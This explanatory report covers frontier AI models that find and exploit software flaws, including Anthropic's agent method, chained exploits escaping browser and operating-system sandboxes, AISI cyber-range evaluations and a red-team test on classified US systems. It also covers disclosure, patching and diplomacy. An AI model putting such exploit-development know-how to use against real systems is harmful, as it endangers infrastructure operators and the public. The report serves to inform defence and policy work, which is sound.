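# AI models that find software vulnerabilities as a subject of diplomacy between states

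## Software flaws, critical infrastructure and the governments involved

Since April 2026, the most capable AI models have been able to find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them, which until recently only a small number of specialists could do. Power grids, banks, hospitals and government offices in almost every country run on such software. Governments therefore began to discuss these models at summits, within alliances and at the United Nations.

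Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, set this off. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company kept it from general release. Much of the argument between governments since then has been about how long a flaw goes unfixed and who learns of it first.

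### A flaw in a water utility

In an invented example, a town's water utility lets its engineers log in from home to check tank levels and to start or stop pumps. They use a remote-access program that a small company has sold to several hundred utilities. When an engineer forgets a password, the program opens a temporary session for choosing a new one. Because of a programming mistake, it never checks whether the person asking is an engineer, so anyone who sends the right request over the internet gets a session with an engineer's rights.

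The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from government documents, and some of them extend beyond software to office procedures, physical controls and even "the inability to withstand adversity." The narrow sense is the useful one for AI models that read code. It includes configuration because an intruder could get in just as easily if the program were sound but the utility had never changed the factory password.

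An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Here it might be a twenty-line script that sends the request and takes over the session. Someone who knows that a check is missing still has to write a script that reliably gets through, and for most flaws that has taken a good deal of expertise.

As long as the software company does not know about the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day and has no fix. NIST's *zero day attack* entry uses the phrase "previously unknown" without specifying who does not know, but Anthropic and TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a trade reference article, both specify the people who would have to fix the flaw. The utility's flaw is therefore a zero-day even if a criminal group or an intelligence service has known about it for years. Once the flaw is public, TechTarget calls it an n-day, but a utility that still runs the old version remains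 vulnerable.

A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Suppose the company adds the missing check and releases version 4.2. A utility that stays on 4.1 still has the vulnerability, and more people now know about it.

The remote-access program connects to the controllers that run the pumps and valves and dose the chlorine. Computers that control physical equipment are called *operational technology*. NIST's definitions of the term include industrial control systems, building management, fire control and the mechanisms that lock and unlock doors, and NIST notes elsewhere that every kind of critical infrastructure contains some operational technology. The invented flaw is in an ordinary program rather than a controller, but it matters because the program can send commands to the controllers.

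Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country. Since 2001, US law has defined it as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*). The definition depends on how a system's failure would affect the whole nation, not on the type of system. One town's waterworks might therefore not qualify, but several hundred with the same flaw in the same program very likely would.

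### From discovery to installation

Software makers and security researchers handle such flaws through a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the public learns of the flaw once the patch is available. Five organizations from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain describe the current form of this process in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the civilian body that coordinates the protection of American infrastructure.

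In the water case, a researcher testing the remote-access program notices the missing check. She does only what is needed to confirm it, then reports it to the company. The guide asks makers to set this limit on testing and to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. It also suggests that they acknowledge reports within two or three business days and provide a separate address for them, because customer-support staff may overlook reports or disclose them by accident.

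The company now knows about the flaw, so it is no longer a zero-day in the strict sense, but the utility is no safer. A programmer still has to trace the cause, write the fix, test it and, if the company follows the guide, look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement known as an embargo. The agencies are wary of long embargoes because somebody hostile may find the flaw independently, and because a leak becomes more likely as more people take part. Independent discovery becomes a greater worry when many people can use a model to search the same code.

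If a software maker doesn't respond to a vulnerability report, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. One of the main coordinators is CISA's Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program, which covers operational technology and medical devices as well as office software. The program collects reports, analyzes them with the maker, coordinates the fix, gives users time to apply it and then publishes the details. If the maker is unresponsive or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, whether or not a patch exists.

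Disclosing a flaw before a fix exists alerts attackers to it. But CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in its disclosure policy that silence does not guarantee secrecy, because people routinely discover and disclose flaws before makers have had a fair chance to fix them. CERT/CC also admits that 45 days can be a tough deadline for a large organization, and doubts that a shorter one would help. The deadline is a compromise that puts pressure on the maker and lets users who know of the danger take other steps, such as disconnecting the program from the internet.

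When the patch is ready, the company publishes it with an advisory, and the flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalog that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name. Some companies would prefer to include the fix in a routine update without mentioning it. The guide advises against these "silent fixes" because customers are far less likely to install an update when they do not know what it is for. Publication also carries a risk, since an attacker can compare version 4.1 with version 4.2 and see what changed.

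According to CERT/CC, the process usually produces a fix or advice on limiting the damage, together with a public record of the flaw. Someone else has to install the fix. This hardly matters for a flaw in a website or a cloud service, because the company that writes the fix often runs the service too and can repair it directly. The remote-access program, however, runs on machines owned by hundreds of separate utilities, and each one has to install version 4.2. SQ Magazine reported that on 1 May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to switch on automatic updates, even for the small computers inside equipment. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that delays in patching raise the risk especially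 for "operational systems with long update cycles," which would include a water utility's pumps.

Anthropic followed the same routine for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It reported them to the software's maintainers and publicly described some that already had patches. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text describing the flaw. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but when Anthropic releases the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had those details in April.

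### Who takes part

The water case involves three kinds of company: the maker of the remote-access program, the utility that runs it and, since 2026, the developer of any AI model that somebody uses to search the program for flaws. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and which models qualify changes quickly. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering vetted security teams a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

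"General-purpose" is an important part of the definition. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill in attack to its strength in coding and reasoning. This suggests that any developer who builds a model good enough at ordinary programming will also have built a cyber-capable model, meaning one that can find or exploit software flaws at least as well as skilled human specialists. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse a customer or close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

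National cyber agencies receive reports, coordinate fixes and issue warnings. Many of them belong to intelligence services. Of the six officials who signed the Five Eyes statement, only CISA's acting director came from an agency that is not part of an intelligence service. The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British centers all belong to their countries' signals-intelligence organizations. The US National Security Agency is also a signals-intelligence organization, and its press release on the July disclosure guide lists foreign signals intelligence as its first mission and the defense of national security systems as its second (NSA, 2026). An intelligence service can use a flaw that nobody else knows about. The United States has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerability Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The procedure's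 charter exempts flaws that people report through CISA's disclosure program. Without that exemption, researchers might well hesitate to report flaws there.

The joint June statement named no model or company. New Zealand's NCSC was more direct about the cause in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), citing frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale." Utilities often receive such advice through an industry body. WaterISAC, which serves the American water sector, published its notice, *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the day after the July guide came out.

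Government institutes that test AI models are newer than the cyber agencies. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They work with AI developers to examine what a model can do, sometimes before its release. A government can learn from these tests that a model is dangerous, but the tests don't fix vulnerabilities in software.

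### Cyber diplomacy before and after April 2026

States were negotiating over cyberattacks long before AI models could carry them out. Russia introduced a draft resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Hurel's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* dates formal negotiations from 2004. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms of conduct for states. Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026) follows the talks from there through two further working groups to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It held its organizational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

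The UN talks had concerned what states do to one another. In 2026 a few private companies, most of them in one country, produced the new capability, and foreign governments were dealing with a company about a danger to their own infrastructure. Within days of the announcement, the European Commission was working with Anthropic on safeguards, as White reported in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*. Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and in June the US government restricted foreign nationals' use of the company's Fable model, according to Goargula AI News (2026), summarizing a *Guardian* report. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* therefore went too far in claiming that the leading AI companies operate beyond the authority of government and that only the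 industry could contain the risk. But Goldstein was right that a company made the first decision about who would get Mythos Preview.

The expected pace of change was also new. The Five Eyes agencies wrote of the coming change in attack and defense, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Diplomacy has moved more slowly. The Global Mechanism holds one plenary session a year and a review conference every five years, and 17 years passed between Russia's draft resolution and the 11 norms.

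Leaders' meetings could move faster, but AI was only one of the subjects on the agenda. PBS News' *Trump and Xi Jinping will hold talks in Washington* (2026) put trade ahead of AI in its headline. AFP's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) added the war in Iran, and reported that the two presidents had confirmed they would meet a third and a fourth time before the end of the year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the third meeting, has one sentence on AI.

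The main events of 2026, in order:

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- May: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Beijing.
- June: The United States restricts foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable model.
- June: The G7 leaders meet in Évian, France.
- 22 June: The Five Eyes cyber agencies issue their joint warning on frontier AI.
- July: The NATO leaders meet in Ankara.
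- September: Governments meet at the United Nations in New York.
- 24–25 September: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.
- December (planned): The G20 leaders meet in the United States.

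## What it means for a model to expose a vulnerability

Reporters and politicians have described Claude Mythos Preview and its successors as finding flaws, exposing them, hacking systems and breaking into them, often as if these were the same thing. At the water utility, they would be very different. A model might only have noticed some code that looks wrong, or it might have confirmed that the login check is missing or written a script that gets through. It might also have combined that flaw with others, or moved from the remote-access program to the pumps while the utility's staff tried to stop it. A model can do well at one of these tasks and fail at the next.

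### From a suspicion to an intrusion

An AI model on its own only produces text. To make it search for flaws, somebody connects it to tools that open files, run programs and return the results. The model then works in a loop, choosing an action, reading what happened and choosing another. Developers call this arrangement an agent. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a simple agent in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical report that accompanied Anthropic's April announcement. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a security flaw.

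The agent finds suspected flaws mostly by reading code, looking for places where the programmer assumed something that a hostile user could make untrue. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles logins or data from the internet might get a 5. They then started many copies of the agent on different files so that the copies would not all report the same flaw.

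A lot of suspicious code is harmless because another part of the program catches the mistake. To confirm a flaw, the agent runs the program with input that should trigger it and checks the result. A standard tool reliably detects mistakes in handling computer memory, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. The utility's missing login check would be harder to confirm automatically, because nothing crashes and somebody has to know that the program was not supposed to let a stranger in. As a last filter, a fresh copy of the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

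Writing an exploit takes more skill than causing a crash. A crash shows that the program has a flaw, but an attacker usually wants to control what the program does. Anthropic grades its models' results on a five-level scale that runs from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs. Operating systems and browsers have protections meant to stop an attacker partway, so the agent has to try an approach, see why it failed and adjust it until it works.

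An attacker often can't do much with a single flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguished between turning a flaw into an "exploit primitive," which is roughly the ability to do one forbidden thing, and combining several primitives into a complete attack. They wrote that Mythos Preview's ability to do both had worried them most. In one case, the model combined four flaws in a web browser. Browsers run a web page's code inside a sandbox, which keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. The exploit escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

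An intrusion through a network begins with control of a single machine. The agent must work out what else is connected, find passwords or further flaws, and move from machine to machine until it reaches what the attacker wants. Keeping track of a long plan matters more than any one clever step. In a defended network, staff and monitoring software watch for this behavior, and one careless action can alert them. Public evidence about AI models is thinnest for this kind of intrusion.

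### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Over several weeks, a small team used it mainly on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, with some offline work on commercial programs. They counted thousands of flaws they believed to be of high or critical severity, and many were ten or twenty years old.

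The oldest flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet traffic. The code checked one end of a range of numbers sent by another computer but not the other. The missing check was harmless by itself, but a number far enough outside the expected range caused an arithmetic overflow that made two contradictory conditions true at once, and the system then tried to write to an invalid address. A thousand runs of the agent on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

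Another flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Researchers had long tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files without catching the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be difficult to exploit. They also described a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for that flaw. Anthropic's own examples therefore include flaws that the model found and confirmed but did not turn into a way to take over a machine.

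People had checked only some of the findings. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic reasoned that if the rest were similar, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. That estimate may well be right, but the company sent its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical. Fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had patches at the time, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details of the rest, and outsiders could not check them.

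The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, suggests that the largest change was in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that it had identified more than 500 zero-days in open-source libraries. But it was bad at exploiting them. When Anthropic gave it flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway to control another 29 times. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed these flaws in the next version.

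Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused a couple of hundred crashes at the two lowest levels of the five-level scale and reached the third level once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Ten is a small share of about 7,000 runs, but an attacker may need to control only one program.

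Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. This suggests that an attacker may no longer need a specialist's skill, though it is an anecdote and the engineers worked at an AI company.

### Tests by the British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time by having the model break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would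 take a human expert around 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology.

AISI caps the amount of text that a model may process in each attempt. It counts the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 100 million tokens would fill several hundred long novels. The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported on it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with GPT-5.5, a model from the American company OpenAI. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main results were:

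| Task | Model | Token limit | Success | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag | Mythos Preview, first version | 50 million | 73% | Self-contained tasks |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | 6 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
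| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 100 million | 1 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |

No model had completed any of the expert capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. But the ranges were easier than most real networks. The model started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The first version failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

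CAISI's published figures come mostly from the joint assessment, which includes the leading American models for comparison. On average, these models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Opus 4.6. The assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives each flaw and has to exploit it, so the test does not measure the ability to find flaws. The leading American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. As the research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), success on ExploitBench means running code inside the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would still have to escape. The institutes had switched off the American models'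 safeguards, which would have blocked some requests from ordinary customers.

AISI estimates progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered that figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could therefore no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Six tasks are also too few to support a precise rate.

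AISI ran several frontier models against its own staging environment, a test copy of its live systems with the same defenses and detection tools. All of the models found flaws worth patching. This is good evidence that models can find flaws in a carefully protected system, though finding a flaw falls far short of taking over the system undetected.

By the autumn The Last Ones was too easy for the strongest models, and AISI had built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. AISI again tested the models without their safeguards,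 and had not yet tested other companies' models on this range. The result largely answers one objection to the April tests, that the designers had left a path for the model to follow. Zero Energy is still a simulation, but the result is much stronger evidence about intrusion than anything AISI had in April.

### The test on classified American systems

On 11 June Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing at the time for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

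On 23 June, a US official speaking on condition of anonymity gave the Associated Press a more limited account than Warner's, which had described an intrusion. According to the version SecurityWeek published, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

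By then some people on social media were wrongly writing that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, explained that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organization probes its own defenses, and that nobody claimed an outsider had got in. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the senator literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. That is a sensible guess from a knowledgeable journalist, but he did not take part in the exercise.

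The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, and SAN reported that the agency had not said what it found. Outsiders therefore do not know which systems the testers chose, how serious the flaws were, whether the testers gave the model source code or passwords, or whether security staff were trying to stop it. "Within hours" is hard to judge without knowing how long a human team with the same access would have taken. The only accounts available are a senator's second-hand one and an anonymous official's narrower one. They agree that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in systems that intelligence agencies work hard to protect. That is significant, but it is far from showing that the model could take over those systems.

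### The dispute over exaggeration

Anthropic has an interest in impressive results because it sells the model. It also chose which flaws to describe, and in April hardly anyone else could examine the rest. Many of the companies that praised Mythos Preview belonged to Project Glasswing, which came with up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. AISI's tests are the best answer to the suspicion that Anthropic overstated its results, since AISI has no model to sell and also found a large advance.

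The complaint about easy targets applies more to the early cyber ranges than to the software that Anthropic searched. OpenBSD and FFmpeg are not easy targets. Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, may have been even harder, because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned its code with several AI tools. Epoch AI reported that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Those tools had probably already found most of the flaws, which suggests that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance in finding flaws than its reputation implied. The curl case has little bearing on the model's ability to exploit flaws.

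AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased when given the right code. Recognizing a flaw in a selected passage is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, where most files have nothing wrong with them. But Anthropic's own method gave each agent a single file to focus on, and a patient attacker could do something similar with a cheaper model. The difficulty would then depend on how many false alarms someone had to sort through. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploitation helps because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

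Among 21 notable organizations, newly cataloged flaws of high or critical severity were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Newer models may not account for the whole increase, because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody has published a test of this.

Others agreed that Mythos was capable but denied that it was unusually so. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks." They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on who could use the models, so they had a reason to play down the difference. Test scores supported their claim, however. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like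 model* (2026), an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on a test called CyberGym, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent.

CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws from a description, is a poor way to distinguish the best models. Epoch AI suspects that the top scores are already about as high as the test's defects allow. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a range of 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead (1 to 5), so the ranges overlap. Epoch AI also found that people had been comparing different versions of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Some early tests used a weaker internal version that was close to GPT-5.5. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on results from AISI and the security company XBOW, calls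 GPT-5.5 a big jump and Mythos a very big one.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was uncertain. This conclusion fits the evidence best, including Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6, which found hundreds of zero-days but could rarely exploit them. The experts who signed the letter also look more right than they did at first, because by December at least two OpenAI models could get through a better-protected network than any in AISI's April tests.

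### Whether a flaw in shared software exposes a country

In April, a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that Mythos carried risks that "expose vulnerabilities in our critical infrastructure." Whether that is true depends on what "expose" means. In one sense, a model exposes a flaw by making it known to somebody. The OpenBSD machines that Mythos Preview learned to crash had been just as easy to crash for years, but after the discovery, Anthropic and the people it told knew how to do it.

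To say that a model has exposed a power grid or a water supply is a stronger claim. The operator has to be running an affected version of the software, an attacker has to be able to reach it, and the exploit has to work with the operator's settings and have serious effects. The flaws in Anthropic's report differ greatly on these points. The FFmpeg flaw requires the target to process a specially made video, which the computers that control an electrical substation probably never do. The OpenBSD flaw would matter to a power company that used OpenBSD on a machine facing the internet, but how much would depend on what the machine did. Crashing a public website would be a nuisance, while crashing a gateway that the control room relies on could be serious.

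The flaw in the hypothetical water utility meets every condition, since a stranger could use it over the internet to stop the pumps. Someone could establish this without attacking the utility, using only a list of the software it runs and a map of its network.

A flaw in sufficiently common software very likely puts some important system within reach of attackers. This supports saying that a country's infrastructure is probably at risk, but not that a particular grid or waterworks is exposed. One could object that this standard is too strict, since several hundred utilities use the program, few of them have an up-to-date map, and attackers won't wait for them to make one. Those are good reasons to act before anyone has proof, especially since operators can take months to install a patch, but they don't show which systems are exposed.

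## How a software flaw becomes a danger to critical infrastructure

An attacker can use a flaw in a water utility's software to cut off a town's water only if several conditions hold. The attacker must be able to reach the flawed program and have a working exploit, the utility must not have installed a patch, and its staff must have no other way to keep the water flowing. AI models have a large effect on some of these conditions and almost none on others.

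### From the flaw to the failure

AI models mostly find flaws that have been in software for years, so they have little effect on whether a flaw is present, though they may add a few when used to write code. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, criticizes companies for pushing staff to write code quickly with AI without asking whether anyone had made sure it was secure.

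The utility's network setup determines whether an attacker can reach the program. A model cannot send a request to a machine that has no outside connection. But a utility may have connected its pump controllers to office computers that are online, and an agent that can move from machine to machine makes that setup less safe.

AI makes the biggest difference in developing the exploit. In 2026, researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, studied two flaws in the web language PHP. They wrote that one person with frontier models had done in a week what would have taken "a world-class team months of work" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

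AI makes the least difference to an operator's ability to fall back on manual control. In December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking control of the distribution companies' computers and opening circuit breakers. They had got in with infected email attachments and stolen passwords, so a model that finds zero-days would have added little. Crews closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. A water utility can similarly keep supplying customers for a while if it has a full tank and someone who can work the valves.

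In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, and some emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. Fifty-nine days before the attack, Microsoft had published a patch for the software flaw that WannaCry used to spread.

### Why operators are slow to patch

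Operators have reasons to wait fifty-nine days before installing a patch, even if the delay looks careless, because a patch can break something. Goldstein, who used to run Chicago's information technology, routinely let patches "bake in" while other organizations found out whether they caused trouble. He thinks this was sensible at the time but is now too risky for anyone.

The risk is greater where a computer controls equipment that runs day and night, because installing a patch can require a restart. An office can restart its email server on a Sunday, but a water utility that restarts the computer controlling its pumps needs a second computer to take over or staff on site to run the pumps by hand. The utility may therefore wait for planned maintenance to install the patch. Certification can also delay a patch. The supplier of a hospital scanner or a plant's safety system may have tested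 and approved it only with particular software versions, and a hospital that installs a patch on its own could lose the supplier's support.

Industrial equipment also tends to outlast the support for its software. A pump controller may work for twenty years, while the company that wrote its software stops issuing patches after five or ten. The operator then has to replace a working machine or keep attackers away from it by other means.

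Small utilities may not have anyone whose job is to install software fixes. It can also be hard to find out who is responsible. When the PHP flaws became public, Wordfence, which protects sites built with the publishing program WordPress, warned that WordPress's automatic updates would not install the fix. The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026) reported that site owners had to find out who looked after PHP on their servers. Large companies have more staff but also put off maintenance. In a KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, 62 percent of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

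The same software component can be inside thousands of products in dozens of countries. An operator in Finland may depend on a few volunteers in another country to fix a flaw in it, then on a supplier in a third country to add the fix to its product. No single government can order everyone in that chain to work faster.

### The attacker's window

The attacker's window runs from when a working exploit exists until the operator has installed the patch. Suppose an attacker starts work on an exploit the day the software maker publishes a patch. If the exploit takes *E* days to write and the operator takes *I* days to install the patch, the window lasts *I* − *E* days, or zero if the operator finishes first.

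One day is a realistic value of *I* for a cloud service. The web host DreamHost had applied the PHP fix across its entire network within about a day of its release, according to a notice quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The 21 days for writing an exploit by hand and the utility's 90 days are illustrative, though the hospitals that WannaCry hit had gone 59 days without the patch. The 12 hours for writing an exploit with AI roughly match the overnight exploit in Anthropic's April report.

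| Operator | Time to install the patch | Window if the exploit takes 21 days | Window if the exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 1 day | None | 12 hours |
| Water utility | 90 days | 69 days | 89.5 days |
| Water utility that hurries | 14 days | None | 13.5 days |

The slow utility's window of exposure grows by about 30 percent, but attackers already had more than two months. The utility that patches within two weeks is far worse affected, because it used to finish a week before anyone had an exploit and is now open to attack for almost the whole two weeks. Faster exploit writing therefore does the most damage to reasonably careful operators, who waited a week or two to see whether a patch was safe and usually came to no harm.

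If an exploit took a week to develop instead of hours, as Wiz reported for PHP, the cloud service would still have no window and the hurrying utility would have one of 7 days. The calculation also assumes that the attacker starts only when the patch appears. If the attacker has an exploit 4 days before the patch, the window is the operator's installation time plus 4 days, which is 5 days for the cloud service and 94 for the slow utility. A long window matters only if the attacker can reach the program and wants to attack it.

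### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs on web servers and builds the pages of roughly 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Both involved requests that fail partway through. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later treat as valid. On a common type of server, an attacker could use this to run commands without logging in.

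Human developers had seen the first signs in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside security audit. They suspected an attack was possible but did not find one. Each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation has called this a "structural failure."

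In 2026 the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos and entered it in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program. The security company Calif began an audit under the program on 30 July, and one of its researchers reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. No attacker is known to have found them first, but a person had noticed the memory problem two years earlier. Wiz's researchers described AI's contribution more precisely as understanding the weaknesses and turning them into an exploit.

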